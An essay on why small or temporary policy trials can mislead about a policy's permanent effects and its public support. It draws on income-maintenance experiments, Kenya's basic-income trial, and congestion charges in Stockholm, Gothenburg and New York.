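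*Scaling Nudges* (2025) examines how existing motivation and substitution effects might make an intervention do less than expected, even when the original study was sound. A reminder to exercise, for instance, might do little for someone who doesn't want to exercise, and it might lead someone else to go to the gym instead of for a run. A pilot that counted gym visits would record the second person as a success.

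### Voters make the same mistake as pilots

Voters also have to predict the effects of scale, and there is evidence that they do it badly. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2016), in *The Demand for Bad Policy when Voters Underappreciate Equilibrium Effects*, asked people in a laboratory to vote on rules for situations where everyone ends up worse off if each person does what is best for themselves. A majority voted against rules that would have solved the problem.

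An invented case of two fishers who share a bay has the same structure. Each can hold back or overfish. The government proposes a daily charge of €1 for a boat that holds back and €5 for one that overfishes. For simplicity, neither fisher benefits from how the government spends the money. The table shows what fisher A earns in a day, and fisher B faces the same choices.

| | Without the charge | With the charge |
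|---|---:|---:|
| Both hold back | €10 | €9 |
| A overfishes, B holds back | €12 | €7 |
| A holds back, B overfishes | €2 | €1 |
| Both overfish | €4 | −€1 |

Without the charge, A and B each earn more by overfishing, whatever the other does, so both overfish and earn €4. With the charge, each earns more by holding back, whatever the other does, so both hold back and earn €9. The charge lowers earnings in every row of the table, but it more than doubles what the fishers take home because it changes what they do.

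A voter who overlooks the change in behaviour will compare €4 with −€1 and reject the charge. If the charge already existed, the same voter would support abolishing it, because that would seem to raise earnings from €9 to €10. But both fishers would then go back to overfishing and end up with €4.

Dal Bó and colleagues found both mistakes. Their participants rejected rules that imposed a direct cost but would have made them better off overall, and supported rules that gave them a direct benefit but made them worse off. They systematically underestimated how much a new rule would change other people's behavior. The researchers also showed that these mistaken beliefs affected how people voted, so the votes did not simply reflect a dislike of charges. Voters in a real referendum may do better, since campaigners and experts can explain the indirect effects, but they can also hear from people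 who have reasons to hide those effects.

A small pilot would not correct the mistake and might make it worse. Suppose the government tests the charge on one of the two boats. The other fisher carries on as before, so the one who pays the charge goes from earning €4 a day to either earning €1 by holding back or losing €1 by overfishing. This participant would truthfully report that the charge cost at least €3 a day. A voter who doubted the policy would then have evidence against it from someone who had tried it.

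Testing the charge on every boat in the bay would let the fishers see one another change. They could compare €9 with the €4 they remembered, and some opponents would probably start to support the charge. Experience might not so easily correct people who wrongly support a policy. In the town with 100 vacancies, half the job seekers found work before the council hired counsellors for everyone, and half would find work afterwards. Those who found work would remember the help they got, and they would have to look up how many people had found work before the programme began to learn that it had achieved nothing.

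## What a known end date changes

Even if a pilot covered everyone in a typical town, they would know when it would end. They would plan around that date, so their behaviour and opinions would partly depend on the policy being temporary.

A payment of $1,000 a month for three years, as in the OpenResearch trial, comes to $36,000. Someone who spread it evenly over forty years would have an extra $75 a month, ignoring interest. A permanent payment would deliver $480,000 over the same period, so the trial provides 7.5 per cent of that. A recipient who keeps a dull job throughout the trial may be making a sensible decision about a windfall, which doesn't tell us much about what the same person would do with thirteen times as much money.

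### Two errors in opposite directions

*Making Inferences from Controlled Income Maintenance Experiments* (Metcalf, 1971; a version appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 1973) worked out what a temporary negative income tax could reveal about a permanent one. An end date distorts both of the ways the tax affects work. The payments make people richer, so they can afford to work less. The payments also shrink as earnings rise, so each hour of work adds less to a person's income.

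A trial understates the response to being richer, because a few years of payments add little to a lifetime's income. Metcalf's correction for this is:

permanent response = measured response × (1 + R)

R is today's value of all the payments people would get after the trial, divided by today's value of the payments during it. For a three-year trial, R is 12.3 over a 40-year horizon with no discounting. It is lower if people value later money less than money now. With a 30-year horizon and a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, R is 2.8, so the permanent response would be 3.8 times the measured one. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, it would be 5.6 times.

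A temporary trial overstates how much less people would work if a permanent policy lowered the reward for working. Suppose someone earns $10 an hour and the scheme takes back half. An hour off costs this person $5 during the trial and $10 after it ends, so anyone planning a course or a long break has a good reason to take it before the trial finishes. Under a permanent policy, an hour off would always cost $5, and nobody would gain by changing when they took it.

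The two errors can cancel out by luck, as in this invented example, which uses the figure of 3.8:

| Hours of work lost per person per year | Permanent policy | Three-year trial |
|---|---:|---:|
| Because people are richer | 38 | 10 |
| Because each hour pays less | 60 | 90 |
| Total | 98 | 100 |

The trial predicts the total almost perfectly. But suppose the government then doubled the payment and still took back half of earnings. If the response to being richer also doubled, the permanent policy would reduce work by 136 hours, while a trial would show a reduction of only 110. A trial that was right about one version of a policy could therefore be quite wrong about a more generous one.

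A basic income does not shrink as people earn more, so a trial that leaves out the tax mainly makes the first error and will tend to make the policy look less harmful to work than it would be. A reassuring employment result from such a trial is therefore weaker evidence than a disappointing one.

Metcalf assumed that people could borrow and save freely, could change their hours at once, and knew exactly when the payments would stop. Poor families often can't borrow, and a family that spends each payment as it arrives might respond to a temporary scheme almost as it would to a permanent one. Slow adjustment has the opposite effect, because a worker who needs a year to find a part-time job may not bother for a three-year trial. Metcalf also noted that some families might expect the government to adopt a similar scheme before the trial ended.

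Experimenters can check the size of the first error by paying some families for longer than others and comparing them, as they did in Seattle and Denver.

### Three, five or twenty years

The United States tested the negative income tax in four experiments, starting in 1968. Three of them included 1,357 households in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, 809 in rural Iowa and North Carolina, and 1,780 in Gary, Indiana (Munnell, *Lessons from the Income Maintenance Experiments*). The fourth ran in Seattle and Denver from 1970 to 1978 (Moffitt 1981, *The negative income tax*). Most of its families were promised payments for three or five years.

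The encyclopedia article *Income Maintenance Experiments* reports that families offered the payments almost always worked less than the control groups. In Seattle and Denver, married men were 5 percentage points less likely to work during the year. According to *Are there treatment duration differences in the Seattle and Denver income maintenance experiments?*, the original analysis found that both husbands and wives cut their work significantly more with five years of payments than with three.

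In Metcalf's model, a longer trial strengthens the response to being richer and weakens the incentive to take time off before the end date. People in the five-year group reduced their work more than those in the three-year group, which suggests that the first effect mattered more, or that people needed time to change their working lives. If so, a permanent scheme would have reduced work by more than the three-year results implied. But the comparison is less secure because about 60 per cent of the households were also in a job training experiment, and the original analysis made strong assumptions about how the training affected them.

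The twenty-year group should have been the most informative. In an online appendix to *The Long-Term Effects of Cash Assistance*, Price and Song (2025) explain that, midway through, the experimenters told about 150 Denver families they would have the scheme for 20 years. They add that Robins (1984), in *The labor supply response of twenty-year families in the Denver income maintenance experiment*, found few significant differences between these families and the rest.

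This is weak evidence that duration makes no difference. If 80 per cent of people in a group normally work, chance can easily move the figure for 150 people by 6 points either way, which is more than the effect on married men. The families may also have doubted the promise of 20 years of payments, which in fact ended sooner. The group can at most show how people behave in the first few years after being promised a long-term income.

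### Twelve years in Kenya

A newer trial in Kenya separates the effect of promising long-term payments from the effect of the money itself. In 2018 GiveDirectly began paying every adult in 44 villages about $22.50 a month and committed to continue for 12 years. In another 80 villages it paid the same amount for two years, and in 71 it gave each adult about $500 in two instalments close together. Another 100 villages received nothing. Researchers assigned villages to these groups by lottery.

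*Universal Basic Income*, a 2023 paper by Banerjee, Suri and colleagues, reports surveys from late 2019 and early 2020. By then, each of the three groups of villages had received roughly the same amount of money. The main difference between the twelve-year and two-year villages was that people in the twelve-year villages expected ten more years of payments. The table compares each group with the villages that received nothing.

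| Change in village total | Twelve years | Two years | Lump sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Number of businesses, including farms | +14% | +5% | +20% |
| Revenue | +41% | +15% | +72% |
| Revenue minus costs, excluding the household's own labour | +52% | +27% | +65% |

Banerjee and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which a good investment requires a large sum up front, $2,900 in one version. A household with a lump sum can invest immediately, and one with twelve years of payments finds it worthwhile to save up. A household with two years of payments does not, because the payments would be about to stop by the time it had saved enough. If the investment costs half as much, all three invest. People in the twelve-year villages did put much more into savings clubs, whose members take turns receiving the pooled money.

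The evidence for the model is suggestive. The lump-sum villages clearly gained more businesses and revenue than the two-year villages, but the gaps between the twelve-year and two-year villages could be due to chance. If the promise made no difference, a revenue gap at least as large as the one observed would arise about 13 per cent of the time.

Adults in the twelve-year villages did not work less overall, although some moved from paid jobs to working for themselves. This is evidence against the worry that short trials hide a large fall in work, at least in poor villages where people have businesses they would like to start. It is weaker evidence for rich countries, where someone with a steady wage might use a permanent income to retire early.

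The main economic results still come from those first two years, and Niehaus and Suri (2025), two of the trial's researchers, still cite the 2023 paper in their presentation *Cash Transfers*. A separate study followed the villages during the pandemic, and J-PAL's *The Effects Of A Universal Basic Income In Kenya* reports that the long-term payments had the most durable effects, though no version fully made up for lost income. The twelve-year payments are due to end in 2030. As that date approaches, families may start to behave more like those in the two-year villages, so only the trial's early and middle years might resemble a permanent policy.

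Most basic income pilots make monthly payments for a short period, the arrangement that did least for Kenyan businesses. The United States has had more than 250 guaranteed income pilots in a decade, according to the Economic Security Project's *Right on Time* (2026). Americans can usually borrow more easily than Kenyan villagers, so the arrangement may matter less in the United States. Still, people judging basic income by these pilots could underestimate what a dependable payment would let recipients do.

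Approval of the money could also be mistaken for approval of a monthly income. In an earlier GiveDirectly programme, most households given a choice preferred a lump sum to a series of smaller payments.

### The dispute over marriage

The public hears the results of a short trial long before anyone can check whether they hold over the longer term. The researchers in Seattle and Denver reported that the payments caused more couples to split up. *A Retrospective on the Negative Income Tax Experiments*, which grew out of a 2002 discussion among some of the original experimenters, says this "caused a furor" in Congress and the media. The Senate Finance Committee's *Materials Related to Welfare Research and Experimentation* (1978), collected for a subcommittee chaired by Daniel Patrick Moynihan, includes a section on the experiment's effects on work and marriage. Moynihan had earlier championed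 a guaranteed income in the Nixon administration.

The negative income tax never had much support among politicians or voters, so this finding cannot explain its failure by itself. But the finding gave people a new reason to oppose the policy. Someone who was willing to pay for it, and who didn't mind if recipients worked a little less, might still have objected if it broke up families.

At a conference in 1986, the economist Glen Cain challenged the finding that the payments had increased break-ups. Munnell (1986), who edited the proceedings, concluded that the evidence did not reliably support the finding. In 1990 Cain and Douglas Wissoker published a reanalysis in the *American Journal of Sociology* that found the payments had no effect on the rate of break-ups. They argued that the earlier work had not properly separated the effects of the payments from those of the job training. Nancy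 Tuma, one of the original researchers, and her colleague Michael Hannan rejected the reanalysis in the same issue and maintained that the payments had increased break-ups.

The end date creates a problem that neither side could solve with better statistics. A wife who was already thinking of leaving had a reason to go while the payments lasted, just as a worker had a reason to take time off. The trial could then exaggerate the effect of a permanent policy by recording extra break-ups that such a policy would only have spread over a longer period. But another wife might have stayed because the payments were going to stop, when a permanent income would have let her leave. Cases like hers would make the trial understate the effect.

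People also disagree about whether more break-ups would be bad. In the Kenyan trial, GiveDirectly pays each adult separately, so a woman who leaves her partner keeps her money. Reports of domestic violence fell by similar amounts in all three groups, though only the fall in the lump-sum villages was statistically significant. A voter thinking of women trapped in violent homes might welcome some of the extra break-ups.

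Researchers have revised other findings from the American experiments too. For several groups in Seattle and Denver, the reduction in work looked smaller in employers' records than it had in interviews. Riddell and Riddell (2021), in *Welfare versus Work under a Negative Income Tax*, found that random assignment had failed in Seattle and Gary, and that single parents in Denver who were already on welfare worked more under the scheme. Their paper appeared more than 40 years after the Senate discussed the experiments' results.

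Many people expect a quick verdict from a pilot. Widerquist cites a December 2016 headline from *MIT Technology Review*, "In 2017, We Will Find Out If a Basic Income Makes Sense". None of the experiments then in preparation planned to publish findings in 2017. The first alarming or encouraging figure is likely to get far more attention than a correction ten years later, and voters who have never lived under the policy have little other evidence for judging it.

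### Careers, families and norms

*Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?* (Walker, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) reports that in another Kenyan experiment, cash reduced deaths among infants and young children, but death rates largely returned to their earlier level after the payments ended. A follow-up survey might therefore find little lasting gain from a policy that would keep saving lives if it were permanent. Mothers also did 51 per cent less work in the three months before and after a birth. This would count as a reduction in work, but few voters would object to it.

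Other effects fade and later return. GiveDirectly's *What we know so far about the long-term impacts of cash* (2026) describes a Ugandan programme that gave young people about $375 each. Recipients earned more than non-recipients for up to four years, but by the ninth year non-recipients had largely caught up. Twelve years after the grant, during the pandemic, male recipients were again doing better because they had kept more of their work and income. An evaluator could have judged the programme a success, a failure or a form of insurance, depending on the year.

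Careers could change in ways that raise or lower support. New businesses and better training would probably raise it, since other people gain from the jobs and taxes. Early retirement would probably lower it among those who pay for it, though the early retirers would have a strong reason to keep the policy. There is some evidence of career changes from Seattle and Denver. Price and Song (2016) tracked the participants through government records for four decades and found that adults in families offered the payments earned an average of $1,800 a year less after the experiment ended. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes that the loss was mostly between the ages of 50 and 60. The loss is surprisingly large for payments that lasted only three or five years, and much bigger than Metcalf's reasoning would predict. Whatever caused it, nobody debating the policy in 1978 could have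 known about it.

A three-year payment is also a poor reason to have a child, because the child will need support for much longer. A permanent payment might lead people to have children earlier or to have more of them. That would probably be popular in a country worried about its falling birth rate, and less popular where voters already resent paying for large families. Benefits to the children, like the higher earnings that appeared late in Moving to Opportunity, should raise support if voters hear of them.

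The effect on norms about work is the hardest to forecast. If living on the payment became ordinary, taxpayers who think everyone should work might turn against the policy, but others could become less bothered by people who don't work, and so more willing to pay. A short trial with scattered recipients can't show which would happen, because their friends and neighbours still live under the old rules.

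The Seattle and Denver researchers asked participants about work, and Price and Song's appendix gives the results for 16 statements and questions. Only one answer clearly changed. Men offered the payments agreed slightly more than other men that someone who turns down full-time work loses his family's respect. With 16 questions, one shift of that size could be chance. The men also answered early, on average about nine months after they joined.

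## What happens to support when a whole city or country tries a change

A full-scale trial has an end date too, but it covers everyone, including people who would never have volunteered for a pilot, so everyone can find out how the policy affects them. *Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) showed why this might change the result of a vote. A majority may reject a policy that a majority would later want to keep, even if every voter is rational and knows exactly how many people would gain.

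### One hundred voters

Rodrik, in *Understanding Economic Policy Reform* (1996), illustrates the argument with 100 voters. A reform would make 51 of them 5 zlotys richer and the other 49 poorer by 1 zloty. If they all knew which group they were in, the reform would pass by 51 votes to 49. Now suppose that only 49 of the winners know they will win. The remaining 51 voters know that two of them will win and 49 will lose, but not which. Each of these 51 can expect:

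(2 × 5 − 49 × 1) ÷ 51 = −0.76 zlotys

All 51 vote no, and the reform fails, although it would have made the voters 206 zlotys richer in total.

A small pilot would probably not get the reform passed. Pilots usually measure average effects, which these voters already know. Each of the 51 wants to know whether they personally would gain. With ten of them in the pilot, the reform would pass only if both of the unidentified winners were among the ten, and the chance of that is 3.5 per cent. The pilot would have to include 37 of the 51 to give the reform a better than even chance. A smaller pilot could help if it showed that, say, every baker gained, because bakers outside the pilot could then expect to gain too.

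In a full-scale trial all 51 find out. Two of them change sides, and the reform passes.

But the same 51 voters also have good reason to reject the trial. They can work out that a majority will want to keep the reform after the trial, so agreeing to it means accepting the same expected loss. Rodrik points out that a promise to compensate the losers would not persuade these voters either. Once the reform is in place, it has a majority without any compensation, so nobody has to keep the promise.

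Someone may therefore have to impose the change before voters can discover that they like it. Fernandez and Rodrik's examples were Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. In each case an authoritarian government opened the economy to trade against the wishes of businesses, which later became the policy's strongest defenders.

Uncertainty can also lead voters to adopt a policy they will regret. In another of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples, 30 per cent of people gain a lot from a reform and 70 per cent lose a little. Most people do not know which group they will be in, and the large gains make the reform look like a good bet, so everybody votes for it. Once the 70 per cent discover that they have lost, they can vote to repeal it. Voters who wrongly reject a reform learn nothing that would make them reconsider. Over time, a country is therefore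 more likely to repeal a reform it wrongly adopted than to adopt one it wrongly rejected.

### Stockholm

Stockholm's trial of a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the city at busy times, broke an election promise. *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome* (Eliasson, 2014) describes how the Social Democratic mayor publicly ruled out road tolls before the 2002 election. The party won nationally and in the city but needed the support of the small Green party, which demanded a full-scale trial of the charge in return.

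Opponents called for a referendum, confident they would win. Politicians scheduled the vote for September 2006, after the trial, and Eliasson considers this timing crucial. If residents had voted in 2005, they would almost certainly have rejected the charge.

Stockholm started a trial of a congestion charge in January 2006. Drivers paid to cross a line around the inner city, and the amount depended on the time of day. Traffic across the line fell by about 22 per cent compared with 2005, and congestion fell by 30 to 50 per cent. The share of newspaper articles favourable to the charge rose from 3 to 42 per cent. The authorities switched the system off before a referendum, in which 53 per cent voted to keep it. The charge returned permanently in 2007.

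Six surveys between 2004 and 2011 asked people how they would vote in a referendum on the charge. The last column leaves out those who did not know how they would vote.

| Survey | Certainly yes | Certainly no | Yes, among those with an opinion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2004 | 20% | 41% | 43% |
| 2005, just before the trial | 16% | 46% | 34% |
| April 2006, during the trial | 32% | 35% | 53% |
| December 2007 | 26% | 16% | 65% |
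| 2010 | – | – | 67% |
| 2011 | 28% | 14% | 68% |

The rise during the trial looks largest when measured from 2005, when the row over the broken promise was at its height. Support might have partly recovered anyway as people calmed down, just as Connecticut's road deaths would have fallen somewhat after an exceptionally bad year. In April 2006, support was 19 points higher than in 2005 but 10 points higher than in 2004. The 2007 and 2010 figures also need a small downward correction, because those surveys covered only the city, where support tended to be about 3 points higher than in the county as a whole. Even so, a rise from 43 to 68 per cent in seven years is very large.

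Most of the rise in support for Stockholm's congestion charge came from firm opponents softening their views, rather than from more people becoming strong supporters. The share of people who would certainly vote no fell from 46 per cent in 2005 to 14 per cent in 2011, while the share who would certainly vote yes was slightly lower in 2011 than during the trial.

### Support rose among people who saw no benefit

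The obvious explanation is that drivers expected the charge to fail, then changed their minds when they saw the traffic clear. Eliasson tested this using the surveys, which also asked people how they expected the charge to affect congestion, or how they thought it had.

If changing beliefs were the cause, people should have moved from the sceptical group to the convinced group, while support within each group stayed about the same. Suppose half the population thinks a charge works and 70 per cent of them support it, while the other half thinks it doesn't and 20 per cent of them support it. Overall support is 45 per cent. If a further tenth of the population becomes convinced that the charge works, support rises to 50 per cent. So a sizeable change in beliefs produces a fairly small change in support.

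In Stockholm, beliefs about the benefits of the congestion charge changed little. Somewhat more people thought it was beneficial once it had started, but by 2010 and 2011 the figures had fallen back to roughly their 2004 levels. Support rose, however, within every group, whatever its members believed about the benefits. It went from 63 per cent in 2005 to a peak of about 90 per cent among those who thought the benefits were large, and from 35 per cent to a peak of 77 per cent among those who saw some benefits. Even among people who said the charge had no effect on congestion, support more than tripled from its lowest point.

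How much people paid does not explain the change either. Among car owners who often paid the charge, support rose from 15 to 53 per cent. Support also fell and then rose among people without a car, who had nothing to pay.

This result from Stockholm does not fit easily with Fernandez and Rodrik's model, in which a trial changes votes by showing people whether they are winners or losers. On that account, some people should have turned against the charge, especially frequent payers, who faced a clear cost. The model may still explain part of the change, because people can be wrong about how much a charge will disrupt their lives. Winslott-Hiselius, Brundell-Freij and colleagues (2009), in *The development of public attitudes towards the Stockholm congestion trial*, prefer an explanation of this kind. They also found that a better understanding of the charge's concrete effects was not the main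 reason for the change, but they think personal experience taught people what the charge meant for their own wellbeing. They conclude that trials may do more than information to win acceptance for difficult policies.

Eliasson accepts that some drivers were relieved that their lives changed little, but this relief can hardly explain such a large and lasting rise in support among people who never paid.

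There is another reason to doubt that people were carefully working out how the charge affected them. Private car trips across the line fell by around 30 per cent, but car owners' accounts of how they had changed their driving implied a fall of only 5 to 10 per cent. Drivers had apparently not noticed about three-quarters of the reduction they had made. People also misremembered their opinions. The share intending to vote yes rose by 19 percentage points between the 2005 and 2006 surveys, yet in a 2007 survey only 13 per cent said they had become more positive during 2006. Anyone who wants to know whether a trial changed people's minds therefore has to ask them beforehand, because many will later sincerely believe that they have always held their current view.

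Eliasson prefers a more political explanation, which he admits is partly speculative. Most people had no settled view on congestion charging, so they judged it by what it reminded them of. During the dispute, they associated it with taxes, restrictions on drivers and a broken promise. After the referendum, the new centre-right city and national governments, whose parties had led the opposition, agreed to bring the charge back and spend the money on a motorway bypass. That gave the charge democratic legitimacy and made it look less like an attack on motorists. By 2013 no party wanted to abolish it.

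Eliasson and a colleague also surveyed residents of Helsinki and Lyon, who had similar concerns about the environment and congestion to people in Stockholm. Their views on congestion charging resembled those in Stockholm before the trial. This makes it more likely that introducing the charge changed opinion in Stockholm, and less likely that Swedes were simply unusual. The comparison can't separate the effect of driving under the charge from the effects of the referendum and the political deal that followed, because Stockholm had all three.

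### The votes in the suburbs

Some municipalities around Stockholm held their own referendums on the congestion charge, but these had no legal force because the charging zone lay entirely within the city. A majority of voters in the city and these municipalities combined opposed the charge, and critics could reasonably ask why commuters who would have to pay it had no say.

However, the combined total is a poor measure of opinion in the region. Eliasson notes that only municipalities with centre-right majorities held votes, and only where polls already showed that most residents opposed the charge. The total therefore leaves out places likely to vote yes or split evenly. China's choice of rich test sites created a similar selection bias, but here the bias works against the policy.

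The survey of April 2006 is a better guide because it sampled the whole county. Among those with an opinion, 53 per cent were in favour. With about 1,600 respondents, the true figure could easily have been 51 or 55, so the county was probably close to evenly divided when the city voted. People living inside the line paid more on average than people outside it, so city residents were not simply voting to make outsiders pay. They also saved less time, because the worst queues were into the city in the morning and out of it in the afternoon.

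### Dark mornings in 1974

Opinion moved the other way when the United States tried year-round daylight saving time. Congress adopted it during the oil crisis, mainly to save energy. Clocks went forward on 6 January 1974 and were supposed to stay forward for two years. This moved an hour of midwinter daylight from morning to afternoon, so many people set off for work or school in the dark.

Widely quoted polling figures put American approval of year-round daylight saving time at 79 per cent in December 1973 and 42 per cent the following February. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *The Daylight Saving Time Study* (1975) reports that the government's own poll in March 1974 found 54 per cent favourable and 38 per cent unfavourable. Both later approval figures are well below 79 per cent. The difference between them does not necessarily mean that either poll was wrong, because mornings were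 lighter by March and the pollsters may have asked a different question.

The government's poll also asked the 38 per cent who disliked the new system which months they objected to. Fewer than a tenth of them minded it from April to September, and about 30 per cent did in March and October. November to February were the only months that a majority of them objected to.

Congress followed this pattern fairly closely. It restored standard time only for the winter, from November 1974 through February 1975, although it is often said to have abandoned the experiment. An eight-month version ran until April 1975. A poll that March, with the dark mornings gone, found 51 per cent favourable, almost the same as a year earlier. The unfavourable share had fallen to roughly a quarter, and many more people were neutral. Removing the worst part of the policy, like living with Stockholm's charge, seems to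 have reduced opposition more than it created support.

The change had benefits, but they were harder to notice than the dark streets at breakfast time. The department estimated that the change in January cut electricity use by about 0.7 per cent, which was too little for a family to see on its bill. It found a negligible effect on road deaths in January and February and a small improvement in March and April.

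People worried most visibly about children travelling to school. The department compared the first four months of 1974 with the same months of 1973 and found no special danger to school-age children, though it warned that so few die in any one year that chance could hide an effect. As in Stockholm, people's conclusions from living under the policy did not depend much on its measured effects, and in 1974 this counted against the policy.

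The experiment fits Fernandez and Rodrik's second case reasonably well. People supported a change, experienced it and got their representatives to reverse the part they disliked. A vote on the whole change in February 1974 might have ended all of it. The government asked about months separately and learned that most of the objections were to four of them.

### A policy can lose its supporters and survive

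Poland's economic reforms of 1990, though not a trial, show that voters can turn against a policy without getting rid of it. With inflation nearly out of control, the government freed prices and opened the economy almost overnight. Jeffrey Sachs, an American economist who advised the government, argued that reformers should not wait for public agreement, because everyone opposes free prices until they are established.

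Rodrik recounts how the political scientist Adam Przeworski tracked public support for the programme, which stayed high until May 1990, dropped significantly, levelled off and began to fall again in early 1991. Przeworski blamed rising unemployment. Rodrik was not convinced by the statistics, since there were at most 20 observations and unemployment was rising over the same period that support was falling. But he found the explanation plausible because the Czech Republic's government had pushed through strong reforms, avoided high unemployment and kept much of its popularity.

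Former Communists won Poland's 1993 election and reversed some of the reforms, but left the core in place. A policy's survival and an election result are both poor measures of endorsement, and in Poland they lead to opposite conclusions about whether Sachs's approach succeeded. A government may keep an unpopular policy because reversing it would be chaotic, and voters may remove a government for many reasons at once.

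### Gothenburg

Gothenburg, Sweden's second city, introduced a congestion charge modelled on Stockholm's in January 2013, but did not hold a trial first. Opposition was even stronger than in Stockholm, and there was much less congestion to relieve. Eliasson explains that local politicians had seen Stockholm use its charge to obtain national money for transport projects and wanted a similar deal.

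In September 2014, after residents had lived with Gothenburg's congestion charge for more than a year and a half, about 57 per cent of those who took part in an advisory referendum voted against it. The city kept the charge, which was paying for projects the city had already agreed to. Surveys by Maria Börjesson and colleagues found that attitudes had become more favourable since the charge began, but a rise in support from a low enough starting point can still leave a majority opposed.

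The order of events may also have mattered. Stockholm's voters knew during the trial that they would decide whether to keep the charge. In Gothenburg, politicians had committed the money before anyone voted, so residents could vote no to protest how politicians had handled it, even if they had little against the charge itself.

### New York

New York began charging most drivers $9 to enter the busiest part of Manhattan in January 2025. It was the first such scheme in the United States, and it was not a trial. Support had once been higher than at the launch. Streetsblog's *Poll* (2019) reports that 52 per cent of state residents favoured the idea in a Siena College survey six years before the launch.

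Siena also polled voters before and after the launch. Newsmax's *Poll* (2025) gives the results for December 2024, and Mass Transit's *NY* (2025) compares Siena's figures for city voters in March 2025 with Quinnipiac University's. The statewide figures from March to June come from the Siena College Research Institute's *Siena College New York State Poll* (2025). The last column again includes only those who took a side.

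| Poll | In favour | Against | In favour, among those who took a side |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| City, Siena, December 2024 | 32% | 56% | 36% |
| City, Quinnipiac, late February 2025 | 41% | 54% | 43% |
| City, Siena, March 2025 | 42% | 35% | 55% |
| State, Siena, December 2024 | 29% | 51% | 36% |
| State, Siena, March 2025 | 33% | 40% | 45% |
| State, Siena, May 2025 | 39% | 41% | 49% |
| State, Siena, June 2025 | 37% | 44% | 46% |

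Siena changed its question about New York's charge between December and March, so the city's apparent similarity to Stockholm, on a shorter timescale, may partly reflect the new wording. From March, Siena told people that Governor Kathy Hochul thought the charge was working and should remain, and that President Trump called it "nothing more than an unfair tax on working commuters" and wanted to eliminate it. It then asked which position they preferred. Some voters who had no strong feelings about tolls certainly had strong feelings about Trump, which may have affected their answers.

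The two polls of city voters taken around the beginning of March show how much the form of a question can affect the results. Siena and Quinnipiac found almost the same level of support, 42 and 41 per cent, but opposition was 35 per cent in Siena's poll and 54 per cent in Quinnipiac's. In Siena's poll 23 per cent were "in the middle" or didn't know, while only about 5 per cent took no side in Quinnipiac's. Opinion is unlikely to have changed that much in a week or so. Many people who mildly disliked the charge probably chose the middle when Siena let them, and said they were against it when Quinnipiac asked.

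The three statewide polls that used the same question are therefore the safest to compare. Support rose by 6 points between March and May and then fell by 2, while opposition went from 40 to 41 to 44 per cent. The June poll had a margin of error of 4.4 points, so the results are compatible with a small rise in support or no change. The polls also cover only the first six months, and in Stockholm support rose by another 12 points between April 2006 and the end of 2007.

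Unlike Stockholm's political parties, New York's have not come to agree on the congestion charge. In June 2025 Democrats favoured keeping it by 51 to 30 per cent, while three-quarters of Republicans wanted it gone. Voters in the nearby suburbs opposed it by two to one.

The charge seems to have worked. MTA's *ICYMI* (2026), a press release from New York's transport authority, reports that traffic in the zone fell by 11 per cent in the first year and pollution by 22 per cent. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) used Google Maps data to compare New York with other large American cities. It found that speeds in the zone rose by 11 per cent, but that the charge had little effect on air quality. This comparison is more reliable than a before-and-after figure, since air can get cleaner for other reasons.

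Cook and colleagues also found that traffic sped up outside the zone, where drivers don't pay the charge. Each of these trips became only slightly faster, but there are so many of them that they make up most of the total benefit to drivers. This strengthens the case for congestion charging but does little to win votes for it, because drivers who pay $9 know what they paid, while someone in Queens who gets home a minute earlier probably doesn't realize that the charge helped.

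### Measuring support properly

None of these places had a proper control group for opinion. Researchers asked people in Stockholm about the charge for seven years, but they did not ask the same questions at the same times in a similar city without a charge. *Policy evaluation and the causal analysis of public support* (Carattini, Dur and List, 2024) argues that evaluators should routinely study a policy's effect on support alongside its other effects. This would gradually show which kinds of policy gain or lose support after people try them, and why.

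A simple comparison between cities could estimate how much introducing a charge changes support for it. In an invented example, support rises from 35 to 55 per cent in a city that introduces a charge, and from 35 to 42 per cent in a similar city that does not. Something other than local experience, perhaps national news about climate change, probably accounts for 7 of the 20 points, which leaves 13 for the charge. This estimate assumes that opinion in the two cities would otherwise have moved in parallel. It would also be wrong if people in the second city read about the success of the first and changed their minds too.

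Carattini and colleagues suggest that experience may correct voters' mistaken beliefs about a policy, and they hope that good evidence of this would encourage politicians to try sensible but unpopular ideas. Stockholm fits this explanation poorly, since support there rose without much correction of beliefs about congestion. Their proposal to survey beliefs and support together is useful whether or not experience corrects beliefs, because such surveys can show when one changes without the other, as Eliasson's did.

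Laboratory experiments can include the control group that cities lack. In a 2014 study, the economists Todd Cherry, Steffen Kallbekken and Stephan Kroll set up a small market in which people's choices imposed costs on others, and let them vote on a tax to correct this. Trying the tax made participants more willing to accept it. This fits the idea that voters overlook how others will adjust to a tax, because a trial lets them see those adjustments.

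The laboratory experiment lacked most of what Eliasson thinks mattered in Stockholm, such as newspapers, political parties and a mayor who had broken a promise. Participants could also see what they earned with and without the tax, whereas Stockholm's drivers did not notice most of the change in their own driving. The experiment is therefore good evidence that experience can win people over through learning alone when learning is easy, but it does not show that learning won people over in Stockholm.

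### Why some changes gained support and others lost it

The most obvious difference between Stockholm's charge and year-round daylight saving is their initial support, which was a third of people for the charge and more than three-quarters for daylight saving. Opinion moved towards the middle in both cases. Some of this would happen even if experience only made people's answers less extreme, because an unpopular policy has more opponents to win over and a popular one has more supporters to lose. Public debate beforehand may also exaggerate the harm of one policy and the benefit of another, so that the effects people experience are smaller than either side predicted.

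People's experience in the first few weeks probably mattered too. Traffic in Stockholm fell at once, and the crowded trains and technical failures that people had feared did not happen. The daylight saving experiment started in its worst months, when people noticed the dark mornings but could not see any energy being saved. If it had begun in March, Americans would have had eight months of light evenings before their first winter of dark mornings, and they might have judged it more kindly. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because support also rose a lot among people in Stockholm who thought that the charge did nothing.

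Support may also depend on what politicians do after the change. In Stockholm, former opponents of the congestion charge took it over and found a use for the money. Gothenburg's voters saw no similar change, and in New York the governor and the president were still fighting about the charge while pollsters were asking about it. Poland's reformers had no answer to unemployment that satisfied voters. This fits Eliasson's account, but popularity also makes it easier for politicians to agree, so it is hard to say whether the agreement or the popularity came first.

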